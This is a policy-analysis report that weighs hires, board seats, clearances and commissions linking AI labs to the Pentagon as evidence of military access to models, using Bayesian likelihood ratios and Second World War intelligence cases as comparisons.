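# Personnel ties between frontier AI labs and national security institutions as evidence of militarization

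## The ties in question and what they are taken to show

A personnel tie between a frontier AI lab and a national security institution is a hire, board seat, advisory post, security clearance or military commission that links the two. Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok) and Meta. Journalists, campaign groups and some researchers treat these ties as signs that the US military is gaining access to the most capable AI. The question here is how much the ties reveal about that access, not whether the access is good.

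The largest institution on the government side is the Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, also known as the Pentagon. Its main AI office was for years the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. According to the Pentagon statement in Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the office's mission did not change. Some intelligence agencies are part of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, while others, such as the CIA, are separate. The nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) answer to the Department of Energy, a civilian department, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). An AI company that works with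 the NNSA is therefore working with the agency responsible for American warheads, but not with the armed forces.

Most of the argument relies on three ties. The first is the security clearance, a government finding that a person is eligible to see classified information. Seeing any of it also requires a need to know. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI promised that cleared "forward-deployed" engineers, who work alongside a customer to fit the product to its tasks, would help the government use the company's models, and that cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

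The second tie is former officials who hold posts at labs. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former NSA director, to its board. Its national security chief, Katrina Mulligan, served on the National Security Council under President Obama. The term "revolving door" refers to such moves, in either direction, between government posts and the companies that government buys from or regulates.

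The third is the direct commission, which makes a civilian a military officer without the usual path through officer training and the lower ranks. The best-known case is Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) reports that four technology executives joined the unit as part-time lieutenant colonels in June 2025.

### From a ban to classified networks

The ties grew as the labs quickly changed what they would sell. Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company had removed those words in a general rewrite of the page, while keeping a rule against using its service to develop or use weapons. A spokesman said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the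 Pentagon's research agency. Google dropped a similar ban the following year.

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic workflows", chains of tasks that a model carries out largely by itself (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic was the first frontier company to reach classified networks (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*), and OpenAI signed its own agreement in February 2026. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy AI on its classified networks. After a dispute over the limits Anthropic wanted on the use of its models, the Pentagon began moving its classified work off them. About 90% had been moved by September, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (quoted in Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads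 off Anthropic by October*).

### What counts as militarization

A lab militarizes when its models, staff or research priorities come to serve military purposes. These can change independently. An executive may take a reserve commission while the company's models stay off military networks, and a company whose staff have never worked in government may still have models running on those networks.

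Militarization also does not require a single moment of decision. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on AI governance, traces the militarization of AI research to routine institutional choices about accepting military money, publication, licensing, and formal partnerships. The paper deals largely with universities, but OpenAI's policy change fits the description fairly well, since the company presented it as an effort to make a web page clearer. If militarization happens this way, there is no announcement for outsiders to wait for, so they look for outward signs instead.

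Some of those marks have other causes. A foreign state would gain a great deal by stealing a frontier model, so a lab has reason to hire former intelligence officers and vet its employees for security risk. Vetting need not lead to a clearance, and none of this gives soldiers access to a model. Contact with a weapons agency can also be protective. Anthropic worked with the NNSA on a classifier that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from legitimate ones, such as engineering coursework. The agency had to keep its information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so the NNSA supplied example prompts and Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test cases from them.

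Selling office software to the government also falls short of militarization, though this is harder to defend. The Intercept argued in 2024 that even nonviolent uses of ChatGPT would aid an institution whose main purpose is lethality. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that it would be disingenuous for a company to contribute to warfighting platforms and claim no part in weapons. This is a serious point about responsibility, but it bears less on access, because an office assistant gives the Pentagon roughly what any large firm can buy. If such sales counted as militarization, almost every software vendor in the country would be militarized, and the term would describe nothing particular to AI labs.

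### Five levels of access

"The military has access to the model" can describe very different arrangements. It helps to rank them by how far the military can use a lab's models.

Level 1 is ordinary commercial or administrative use. An example is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, which opened in late 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Grok and ChatGPT were added on August 31, 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million GenAI.mil users in the first five months. Their access can be more limited than a private subscriber's. One US official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes at home with a paid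 Claude account as in four hours on government systems.

At level 2 the government tests models in classified settings. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that from April 2024 NNSA specialists probed Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. The Commerce Department does similar work through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported new agreements that provide for tests in classified environments before a model's release. By then the center had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and The Decoder adds that labs supply versions with reduced guardrails for these tests. Testers may therefore see more of a model than any commander does. They rank below commanders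 on this scale because they test what the model could do in the wrong hands rather than put it to use.

Level 3 is deployment on classified networks, where military staff apply a model to real plans and intelligence. The May 2026 agreements cover the Pentagon's Impact Levels 6 and 7. According to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), Impact Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7 supports highly restricted data. Use at this level can come close to combat. In *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) write that the Pentagon used Claude in its January 2026 attack on Venezuela, and to analyze intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran the next month.

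A lab can still keep a good deal of control at level 3. OpenAI says it serves its models only from the cloud, runs and updates its own safety filters, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It also says the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. But the contract language it published lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", subject to stated limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

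Level 4 covers models that were themselves built for military users or had restrictions lifted, not products built around an ordinary model. The clearest sign that the Pentagon has wanted such a model is a clause calling for OpenAI to provide one with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would rarely refuse military requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in a contract document released under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a level 4 model, but it is less clear whether any lab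 has supplied one. OpenAI says that other labs have reduced or removed their guardrails for national security customers, but it names none and has an obvious interest in making the comparison.

At level 5, the government directs the lab's research. For example, a Pentagon office might have the power to tell a company to drop work on a consumer assistant and train a model for missile defense. The 2025 contracts provide for something milder. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), they allow the Pentagon to brief the four labs on missions and threats to "inform development / release of technologies". The Pentagon hoped that the exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The labs agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and to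 comment on its AI strategy. This could well shape what a lab works on, but none of the language that The Intercept quotes gives the Pentagon the power to overrule the company, which direction would require.

One lab can be at several levels at once. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models were on both GenAI.mil and classified networks, with different terms and users for each.

### The inference, and why people rely on it

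This report examines the inference that when a frontier AI lab forms personnel ties to national security institutions, the military is gaining greater access to that lab's models.

Versions of the claim that these ties are evidence of militarization are common, though few people state it so bluntly. Dubach, in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, lists Nakasone's board seat among the signs that OpenAI is well on the way to becoming a defense contractor. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) holds that "money and relationships" paved the way for Silicon Valley's return to the Pentagon, and points to the revolving door and the commissioned executives. A scholarly paper, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), names personnel, along with funding and infrastructure, as one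 of the channels through which the boundary between civilian AI research and defense is eroding.

Other writers who cite the same ties worry instead that companies are gaining influence over the government. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) presents the hiring of former officials as a way for the industry to get weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Toh and Ayoub fear that the commissioned executives' advice could lead the Army to adopt more of their own companies' technology. More sales would probably mean more military use, so either kind of influence could lead to that result, but a lab that is pushing for sales is in a different position from one that is losing control of its models. An appointment alone is consistent with both situations.

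People rely on appointments because the direct evidence is hard to get. When OpenAI announced its classified agreement, it released only excerpts, and Mulligan told a member of the public, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you", as The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reported. The 2025 contracts came out only after a lawsuit, more than a year after the labs signed them. The Intercept received over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, and a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's amended contract was redacted entirely. Toh and Ayoub add that the military's AI inventories are secret and that its intelligence bodies may classify some or all of their AI spending. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more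 about its renamed AI office, as the office's predecessor had done.

Appointments are much easier to see. Companies announce new directors, executives describe their careers in public, and the U.S. Army identified its four new officers and their employers in a press release on the day of the ceremony. Someone with no sources in government can list such ties in an afternoon.

Some personnel ties, though, are nearly as hidden as the contracts. OpenAI says that it has cleared staff on the Pentagon project but not who or how many, and the same lawsuit revealed the contract term that lets its engineers go to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The Pentagon has also announced much of what the ties are supposed to reveal. A department release, for example, covers whether OpenAI's models are cleared for classified networks. The public record is thinnest on the terms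 of use, on whether a lab has altered a model for military customers, and on how much say the Pentagon has over research. An inference from personnel would be most useful on those matters, if it worked.

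## How a personnel tie can count as evidence

A personnel tie is evidence that the military is gaining access to a lab's models only if such a tie is more likely when the military is gaining access than when it is not. A retired general on the board is consistent with a lab militarizing, but also with a lab wanting advice about hackers. If both kinds of lab appoint retired generals equally often, the appointment is not evidence for either explanation over the other.

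Intelligence analysts have long considered whether evidence is diagnostic, meaning that it affects the relative likelihood of competing hypotheses. Heuer (1999) explains the concept in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986. In his example, a fever shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because so many illnesses cause one. Heuer advises analysts to suppose each hypothesis true in turn and ask how probable the evidence would then be. Analysts who do this commonly find that most of the support for their favorite explanation also fits the alternatives.

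The same reasoning can be put as a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes CIA-sponsored trials in which analysts judged only the likelihood ratio of each new item while a computer kept track of the odds. In one of his examples, foreign troops move to a border, and an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The ratio is 2, so the odds of war double. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

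### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative, not estimates. The hypothesis is that a lab's best models will be in operational military use (level 3 or higher on the scale of access) within a year. The prior probability is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3.

Suppose that 90% of labs heading for operational use have a former general on the board, and that 60% of other labs do too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If the odds that a lab is heading for operational use were 1 to 3, or 25%, learning that it has a former general on the board raises them to 1 to 2, or 33%.

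Suppose an observer instead learns that the lab requires security clearances for ordinary research staff, who develop the models and do not deal with government customers. If 30% of labs heading for operational use have such a rule and only 3% of other labs do, the ratio is 10. The odds become 10 to 3, a probability of 77%.

| Sign | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Result if the lab has it | Result if the lab lacks it |
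|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former general on the board | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 33% | 8% |
| Clearance rule for ordinary researchers | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 77% | 19% |

A lab heading for operational use is three times as likely to have a former general on its board as to have the clearance rule, but the general is much weaker evidence because other labs often have one too. On these figures, the absence of a general would be stronger evidence than the presence of one. Only 10% of labs heading for operational use lack a former general, compared with 40% of other labs, so a board without one would lower the probability that its lab is one of them to 8%.

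The 77% depends heavily on the 3%, which is hard to estimate. If 10% of other labs required clearances for their researchers, perhaps so that government testers could share classified findings with them, the result would be 50%. It also depends on the prior. With a prior of 5% and the original 3%, the clearance rule would raise the probability only to 34%. Counts of former officials on company boards could replace the 60% with a measured base rate, but analysts would still have to estimate the other numbers. Zlotnick reports the objection that analysts will disagree about the exact figures, and the reply that they disagree anyway and that leaving out the figures only makes the disagreement harder to see.

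### Why several ties may be worth no more than one

Multiplying the odds again for each new tie is valid only if the ties are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. That is, whether a lab is known to be militarizing or known not to be, finding one tie must not make another more likely. Under that assumption, five former officials, at 1.5 each, would raise the probability from 25% to 72%, and two clearance rules in different research teams, at 10 each, would raise it to 97%.

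Personnel ties often fail this test because one hire or contract can produce many of them. If a lab hires a former general who recommends four old colleagues, they may join whether or not the military ever uses the lab's model. If the first hire fully explains the other four, all five still have a ratio of 1.5, and the probability stays at 33%. Similarly, one contract can lead to dozens of clearances, and an observer who counts each clearance as separate evidence counts the contract dozens of times. Heuer warns that many related intelligence reports may be no more informative than a single one. In most real cases, each later tie probably adds a little evidence.

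Zlotnick describes a less obvious version of the problem, in which a great power threatens a small neighbor and then moves troops to the border. The movement can be weaker evidence of invasion than it looks, because "no invasion" includes extreme pressure without an attack. If earlier threats have already ruled out a quiet outcome, the troops are almost as likely under "no invasion" as under "invasion", and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

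"Not heading for operational use" is also a mixed category, covering labs that sell ordinary software to the government and labs that avoid defense altogether. Suppose the prior probabilities are 25% for operational use, 50% for ordinary sales only, and 25% for avoidance. Suppose also that former generals sit on the boards of 80% of the labs with ordinary sales and 20% of those that avoid defense, which averages out to the same 60% as before. Once the public learns that a lab sells to the government, avoidance is ruled out and the probability of operational use rises to 33%. A general on the board then raises it only to 36%. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all accepted Pentagon awards in 2025, so one more retired officer at any of them should barely change the probability.

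### Four causal stories for the same tie

In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quoted Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who saw the hire as part of a trend of OpenAI recruiting important officials to strengthen its relationship and its business with government agencies. Lee's reading is reasonable, but at least four causal explanations can account for a tie like this one, and they predict different orders of events.

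**The hire helps the company gain access.** The company hires someone first, then wins a contract because of that person's contacts or advice. Driscoll was still running the Army when OpenAI signed its classified agreement in February, so he cannot have won that one for the company, but he could help it win later ones. As Army secretary, he pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, the kind of policy that helps an AI company. But he left after reported clashes with Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, so he may not be well suited to dealing with the Pentagon.

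**A lab may hire people to carry out a contract it has already won.** Engineers with security clearances are the clearest case, because nobody can support a model on a classified network without a clearance. Such a tie is strong evidence that the lab already has access, so it adds little when the contract is public. Driscoll's job partly fits this explanation. OpenAI says he will help its teams understand the operational needs of national security institutions, which would be useful to a company that already has such customers. But a lab may also recruit for a contract that it is still negotiating in private. Outsiders will then see the hire before the deal and wrongly conclude that the hire led to the deal.

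**A third factor may cause both the personnel ties and the military access.** Espionage risk, growth or regulation could lead a lab to hire former officials and, separately, go along with military sales. If so, ties and access should appear in no fixed order, but ties should follow the third factor and also appear at labs with no military access. The best evidence for this explanation concerns espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic disclosed in a stock market filing that people had tried to get jobs there under false identities.

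A more capable model is worth more to both foreign spies and American commanders. The lab with the best model could therefore have the most former intelligence officers, hired to protect it, and the most military customers, even if neither led to the other. A growing company will also usually hire more people of every kind and sell more to every kind of customer. Regulation gives labs another reason to employ people who know how Washington works. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures. A lab needs experienced people for such talks whether or not it has any military business.

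**The lab recruits because it lacks access.** It may be shut out or have just lost a customer, and access may never follow. Anthropic's *Enterprise Account Executive, DoW/IC* (2026) advertises a job selling to the Department of War and the intelligence community. Anthropic published it in February 2026 and updated it on August 21, while the Pentagon was moving its classified work off the company's models. The update may have been routine, and the intelligence community includes agencies outside the Pentagon. Still, Anthropic was looking for someone to win military business while it was losing that business. If labs recruit hardest when they are shut out, the likelihood ratio for a sales hire could be below 1.

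When a hire comes before any contract, it may be helping the lab gain access to national security institutions or substituting for that access. An observer cannot tell which until the lab gains access or fails to. Even if a contract follows, the lab might have won it without the hire.

The formula is also harder to apply to ties that are meant to win access. Zlotnick gives the example of President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba, which mattered mainly for their chance to "affect, not reflect" Soviet policy. An analyst applying the formula mechanically might raise the odds of missiles because Kennedy was more likely to issue warnings if missiles were on their way, even though he hoped the warnings would make the shipments less likely. Similarly, when a lab hires a former official to win contracts, the hire should be judged by its effect. Zlotnick suggests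 imagining that the odds were even before the news and estimating what they would be after it. That estimate can serve as the likelihood ratio. For Driscoll's appointment, considered purely as a way to win access to the Pentagon, the ratio is probably not much above 1.

### What the post is for

The person's job at the lab can help narrow down the causal explanation. A former officer who sells software and one who looks for spies have similar biographies, but their jobs bear on different levels of access.

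| Function | Level of access it could bear on |
|---|---|
| Selling to defense and intelligence agencies | 1 to 3, if the sales succeed |
| Building for military users | 1 or 3, depending on the network; 4 if the work changes the model itself |
| Securing the lab against spies and thieves | None |
| Securing a product for government networks | 1 or 3, depending on the network |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 2, if the government takes part |
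| Lobbying and policy | None directly, though it can affect the terms at any level |
| Governing (a board seat) | None by itself; a board might have to approve a move to 4 or 5 |

Building for users is the most informative function. OpenAI's job advertisement *Forward Deployed Engineer, Gov* describes engineers who embed with defense and intelligence customers and take applications from first prototype to stable use. It lists an active TS/SCI clearance, which covers top secret material and intelligence held in restricted compartments, among the things that would suit a candidate. The engineers also report what they learn in the field to OpenAI's research and product teams to influence how models develop. This is about as close as an ordinary job comes to level 5, although a company can learn from its customers without taking orders from them.

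Job postings outside engineering also list the same clearance. Anthropic required it for its *Head of National Security Sales (DoW/IC)*, a post paying up to $700,000 a year, and strongly preferred candidates with existing contacts across the national security community. For its *National Security Policy Lead* (2026), the company wanted someone who held the clearance or had held it in the previous two years. That person would mainly design and argue for policy proposals, but would also promote cooperation with the government on testing and deployment. A clearance requirement for a sales or policy job is therefore much weaker evidence than the ratio of 10 in the worked example suggests, since that ratio applied only to ordinary researchers.

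Security work is easy to misread because it can mean either protecting the lab or getting its products approved for government use. Former intelligence officers who watch for spies inside a lab give the military nothing. Hiring a compliance specialist may be much more revealing, although few journalists would write about it. Anthropic advertised for one to obtain government approvals up to Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's standard for secret information, and approvals for intelligence agencies. Companies seek such approvals to put their products on the networks they cover. Job titles do not always distinguish the two kinds of work. OpenAI's *Forward Deployed Security Engineer* belongs to the team that protects the company's own technology and staff, but also supports public-sector customers.

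Jobs testing models for dangerous capabilities can look the most military of all, even when they have little to do with military use. OpenAI has advertised for a specialist to find out how its models could help real cyberattackers and whether its safeguards would stop them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment* describes an OpenAI opening for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, with a base salary of up to $445,000. Some of this work also needs the government's help. Anthropic turned to the NNSA because a private company would struggle to assess nuclear risks alone. One would therefore generally expect a lab that worries about misuse to employ weapons experts, whether or not it has a military customer. The test results could also interest a military customer, since measuring how well a model attacks computer networks also shows how useful it would be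 for attacking an enemy's.

Board seats are the hardest ties to classify. A director such as Paul Nakasone has authority over the whole company but does not install its models on anyone's network, so his seat is consistent with any level of government access to the models, including none.

### What the labs and the military choose to announce

OpenAI itself announced Driscoll's appointment to a position it had created for him, but a newspaper revealed its CIA hires, citing a person familiar with the company's plans. Outsiders therefore see the ties that a lab or an army wanted to publicize, plus whatever reporters and courts have uncovered, which is not a fair sample.

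Heuer suggests noting how easily someone could conceal or fake each item of evidence, and whether they have a reason to. A lab that wants government customers has a reason to publicize a famous general, and an army that wants to look modern has a reason to publicize a famous engineer. Both have reasons to keep quiet about cleared staff. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that state-backed actors could pressure its employees. A public list of employees with clearances would help those actors choose targets. As a result, well-known advisers probably get too much attention and working engineers too little.

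Selective announcement can even reverse what a tie implies. Suppose the former general is instead an adviser whom the lab need not announce, with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose also that labs heading for operational use announce such advisers half the time, because the work is sensitive, while other labs do so 90% of the time, because they are looking for customers. The probability of an announcement is then 0.45 if the hypothesis is true and 0.54 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.83, so the announcement lowers the probability of operational use from 25% to 22%. These figures are also invented, and a lab proud of its military work might behave in the opposite way. In either case, the likelihood ratio should be calculated for the announcement, because that is what the public observes.

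A lack of reported ties needs the same treatment. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer tells analysts who find no evidence of something to ask whether it did not happen, cannot normally be observed, is being concealed, or has not been looked for. Before India's nuclear tests in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer objects that India might have been hiding its preparations, in which case analysts could not expect to see any. Similarly, a lab with no announced military ties may have ties it has not disclosed. In the worked example, the absence of a general from the board lowered the probability to 8%, but that calculation assumed that anyone could check who was on the board.

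People also tend to adjust too little for what they cannot see. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics looked at a diagram of reasons a car might not start and estimated how many of 100 failures each would explain. A second group saw the diagram with three of its main branches removed. They should have moved all the missing failures into the category "other problems", but that category grew only half as much as it should have. Readers of a list of announced appointments may well make the same mistake about the ties it omits.

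Job advertisements partly solve the problem that labs can stay silent about appointments. To fill a post, a lab has to describe it, including the clearance it wants and the customers involved. But an advertisement shows only what the lab was looking for, and an outsider may never learn whether anyone got the job.

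## Wartime cases in which the outcome is known

Outsiders cannot yet check most inferences about AI labs, but archives and memoirs now show what many of the people involved in the Second World War were doing. In two of the cases below, observers tried to detect a secret bomb program from the behavior of scientists. The cases of Los Alamos and William Knudsen concern military commissions, and for these we can ask what an observer would have concluded and whether it would have been correct.

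### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. They reported this in the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. Ptak, a dealer in science books, writes that the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists but drew no public attention after it was published.

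Germany invaded the Soviet Union the next year, and Flyorov became a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he followed uranium research in his spare time and noticed that foreign articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly before the war, had stopped. He inferred that the work had become secret and that other countries were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to scientists and officials, including his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, and to Stalin.

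He was right about the United States, which by 1942 was committed to building a bomb. But the silence had begun before there was a large bomb program, and the government did not impose it. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces it to a long campaign by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who feared what Germany might do with the research. As late as April 1940, the government's uranium committee offered Szilard no more than an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee of physicists controlled all American publication on the subject.

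If American officials had later decided that a bomb was impractical, the journals might well have been just as empty when Flyorov looked. The belief that a bomb was possible helped cause both the silence and the program. The silence also extended beyond uranium. TIME reported in the early 1940s that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

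Flyorov's inference from the silence in the journals was largely mistaken about Germany. According to Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026), he told Stalin that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a fission bomb. Weart notes that German scientists had stopped publishing on fission when the war began. Germany did have a uranium project, but it never came close to a bomb. Flyorov was right about the Anglo-Americans, but someone with only the journals to go on could not have told the two cases apart.

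The letters also mattered less than the popular story suggests. Linda Hall Library says Stalin started a bomb program promptly after hearing from Flyorov, but Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defense Committee, recalled the letters as one of the essential factors in the decision, but Soviet spies had already supplied more direct evidence. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb geographies*, date the first intelligence reports of British and American bomb work to shortly after the German invasion in June 1941. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, date them to the autumn of that year. When the government ordered uranium research to resume on September 28, 1942, it therefore did not have to rely on Flyorov's argument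 from missing papers.

Flyorov's own career gives a small reason not to read much into rank, because his work became far more important to the military after he stopped being an officer. The army released him in June 1942 so that he could return to physics, and from 1943 he worked in the laboratory that developed the Soviet bomb.

### Lecture lists and the German bomb

Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, used a better sign. After he and Otto Frisch worked out in 1940 that a uranium bomb was feasible, British intelligence asked him, through an intermediary, how to find out what Germany was doing. In an oral history recording from the American Institute of Physics, he recalls suggesting that they check whether certain physicists were away from their universities or had many visitors. His list began with Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in Germany. He was told that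 Heisenberg had lectured in Cambridge in 1939 and that there was no record of him leaving Britain.

Peierls was horrified, and decided to do his own intelligence work from publications. Each semester a German journal, the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, printed a list of the physics lectures at every German university. He trusted these lists because a false entry would have attracted attention locally. They showed practically all the German physicists in their normal places, teaching their normal subjects. Heisenberg, who taught at Leipzig, was an exception. He was not lecturing, and a Leipzig student who had written a thesis on a topic that would have interested him thanked another professor for help. Peierls also noted who was writing abstracts of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation, which gave him more names. He concluded that there was "some mild work going on, but no crash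 program".

Heisenberg's absence suggested that a project existed, but not how large it was. To judge its size, Peierls had to look at the ordinary lecturers. He also compared them with physicists elsewhere, and said that a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different.

The American government took longer to reach the same view. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) writes that American scientific, military and political leaders deeply believed in the abilities of German scientists and thought the German project was well ahead. The Alsos mission, a team of American soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Europe to find out how far the project had progressed. In 1944 American investigators found evidence that Germany was far behind and would almost certainly not have a bomb before the war ended. In *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*,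 an article for the CIA, Lowenhaupt writes that the Germans were still just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction when the war ended, and he blames poor coordination and "paltry official backing". Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved such a reaction in December 1942.

Peierls was therefore right, unlike those who reasoned from the reputation of German science. He told the story after the war, when he knew the answer, so his reasoning may have been less tidy at the time. He also acknowledged that his method had a limit, since British and American physicists were away from their universities "not only because of the atomic energy". Many American nuclear physicists, for example, had gone to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop radar. Absence from normal work could show that scientists had joined the war effort, but not what they were working on.

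An observer who tracks people also learns more about the present than about the future. In the second half of 1941, Kurchatov was on the Black Sea protecting warships against magnetic mines, and an observer who learned this could have correctly concluded that the Soviet Union had no serious bomb program. Kovalchuk and colleagues count only 100 people, including support staff, at his nuclear laboratory even in 1944. That September, Kurchatov complained to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, that the state of the work was "completely unsatisfactory". The Soviet Union tested a bomb five years later, in 1949, though American experts had generally thought 1953 was the earliest probable date. Houghton finds that many of their estimates used no information from the Soviet Union, only American and German experience.

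### Civilians under military control at Los Alamos

The scientists who built the American bomb nearly became army officers. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to be military, with its scientists in uniform. J. Robert Oppenheimer, its scientific director, at first agreed. Seidel recounts in *“Military laboratory” evolves into academic outpost* that the plan ran into trouble when Oppenheimer tried to recruit Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, who were then working on radar at MIT. They met in a New York hotel on January 30, 1943. Bacher asked Oppenheimer who would have final authority over the laboratory, and later recalled that "it took some time to get it out of him". The physicists were horrified to learn that they would have to take commissions. They argued that in any dispute the laboratory would have to obey its military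 superiors and would lose its scientific autonomy.

Groves postponed the plan and later let it drop. He and James Conant, President Roosevelt's science adviser, set out a compromise in the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), dated February 25. The laboratory would be strictly civilian during its early experiments. Once large-scale and dangerous work began, no earlier than January 1, 1944, the scientific and engineering staff would be commissioned officers, though nobody already there would have to accept a commission. Bacher joined but submitted a resignation that would take effect when the laboratory became military. Rabi stayed at MIT and acted as a consultant. Seidel writes that Groves never raised the conversion again and that none of the recruits put on a uniform. The Army did send soldiers, some of them technically trained, to work at Los Alamos, but the scientific staff remained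 largely civilian.

The government still controlled the laboratory. Under the terms that Groves and Conant set, a Military Policy Committee of senior officers and civilian science administrators decided the laboratory's goals, and Oppenheimer had to achieve them as early as possible. Groves had executive responsibility for the whole project. The Army guarded the site, and Oppenheimer was responsible for secrecy among the civilian staff and their families. The University of California managed the civilian side under a contract with the War Department. On the scale of access to AI models, this would be level 5, government direction of research, and it did not require any scientist to hold a military rank.

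Commissioning the scientists as officers would probably have changed how they could resist. The physicist Edward Condon, a civilian who came to Los Alamos as Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned because he disagreed with Groves's policy of keeping each group's knowledge separate. As an officer, he would have needed the Army's permission to leave. Rank therefore mattered more to the scientists' freedom than to whether the military would get its weapon.

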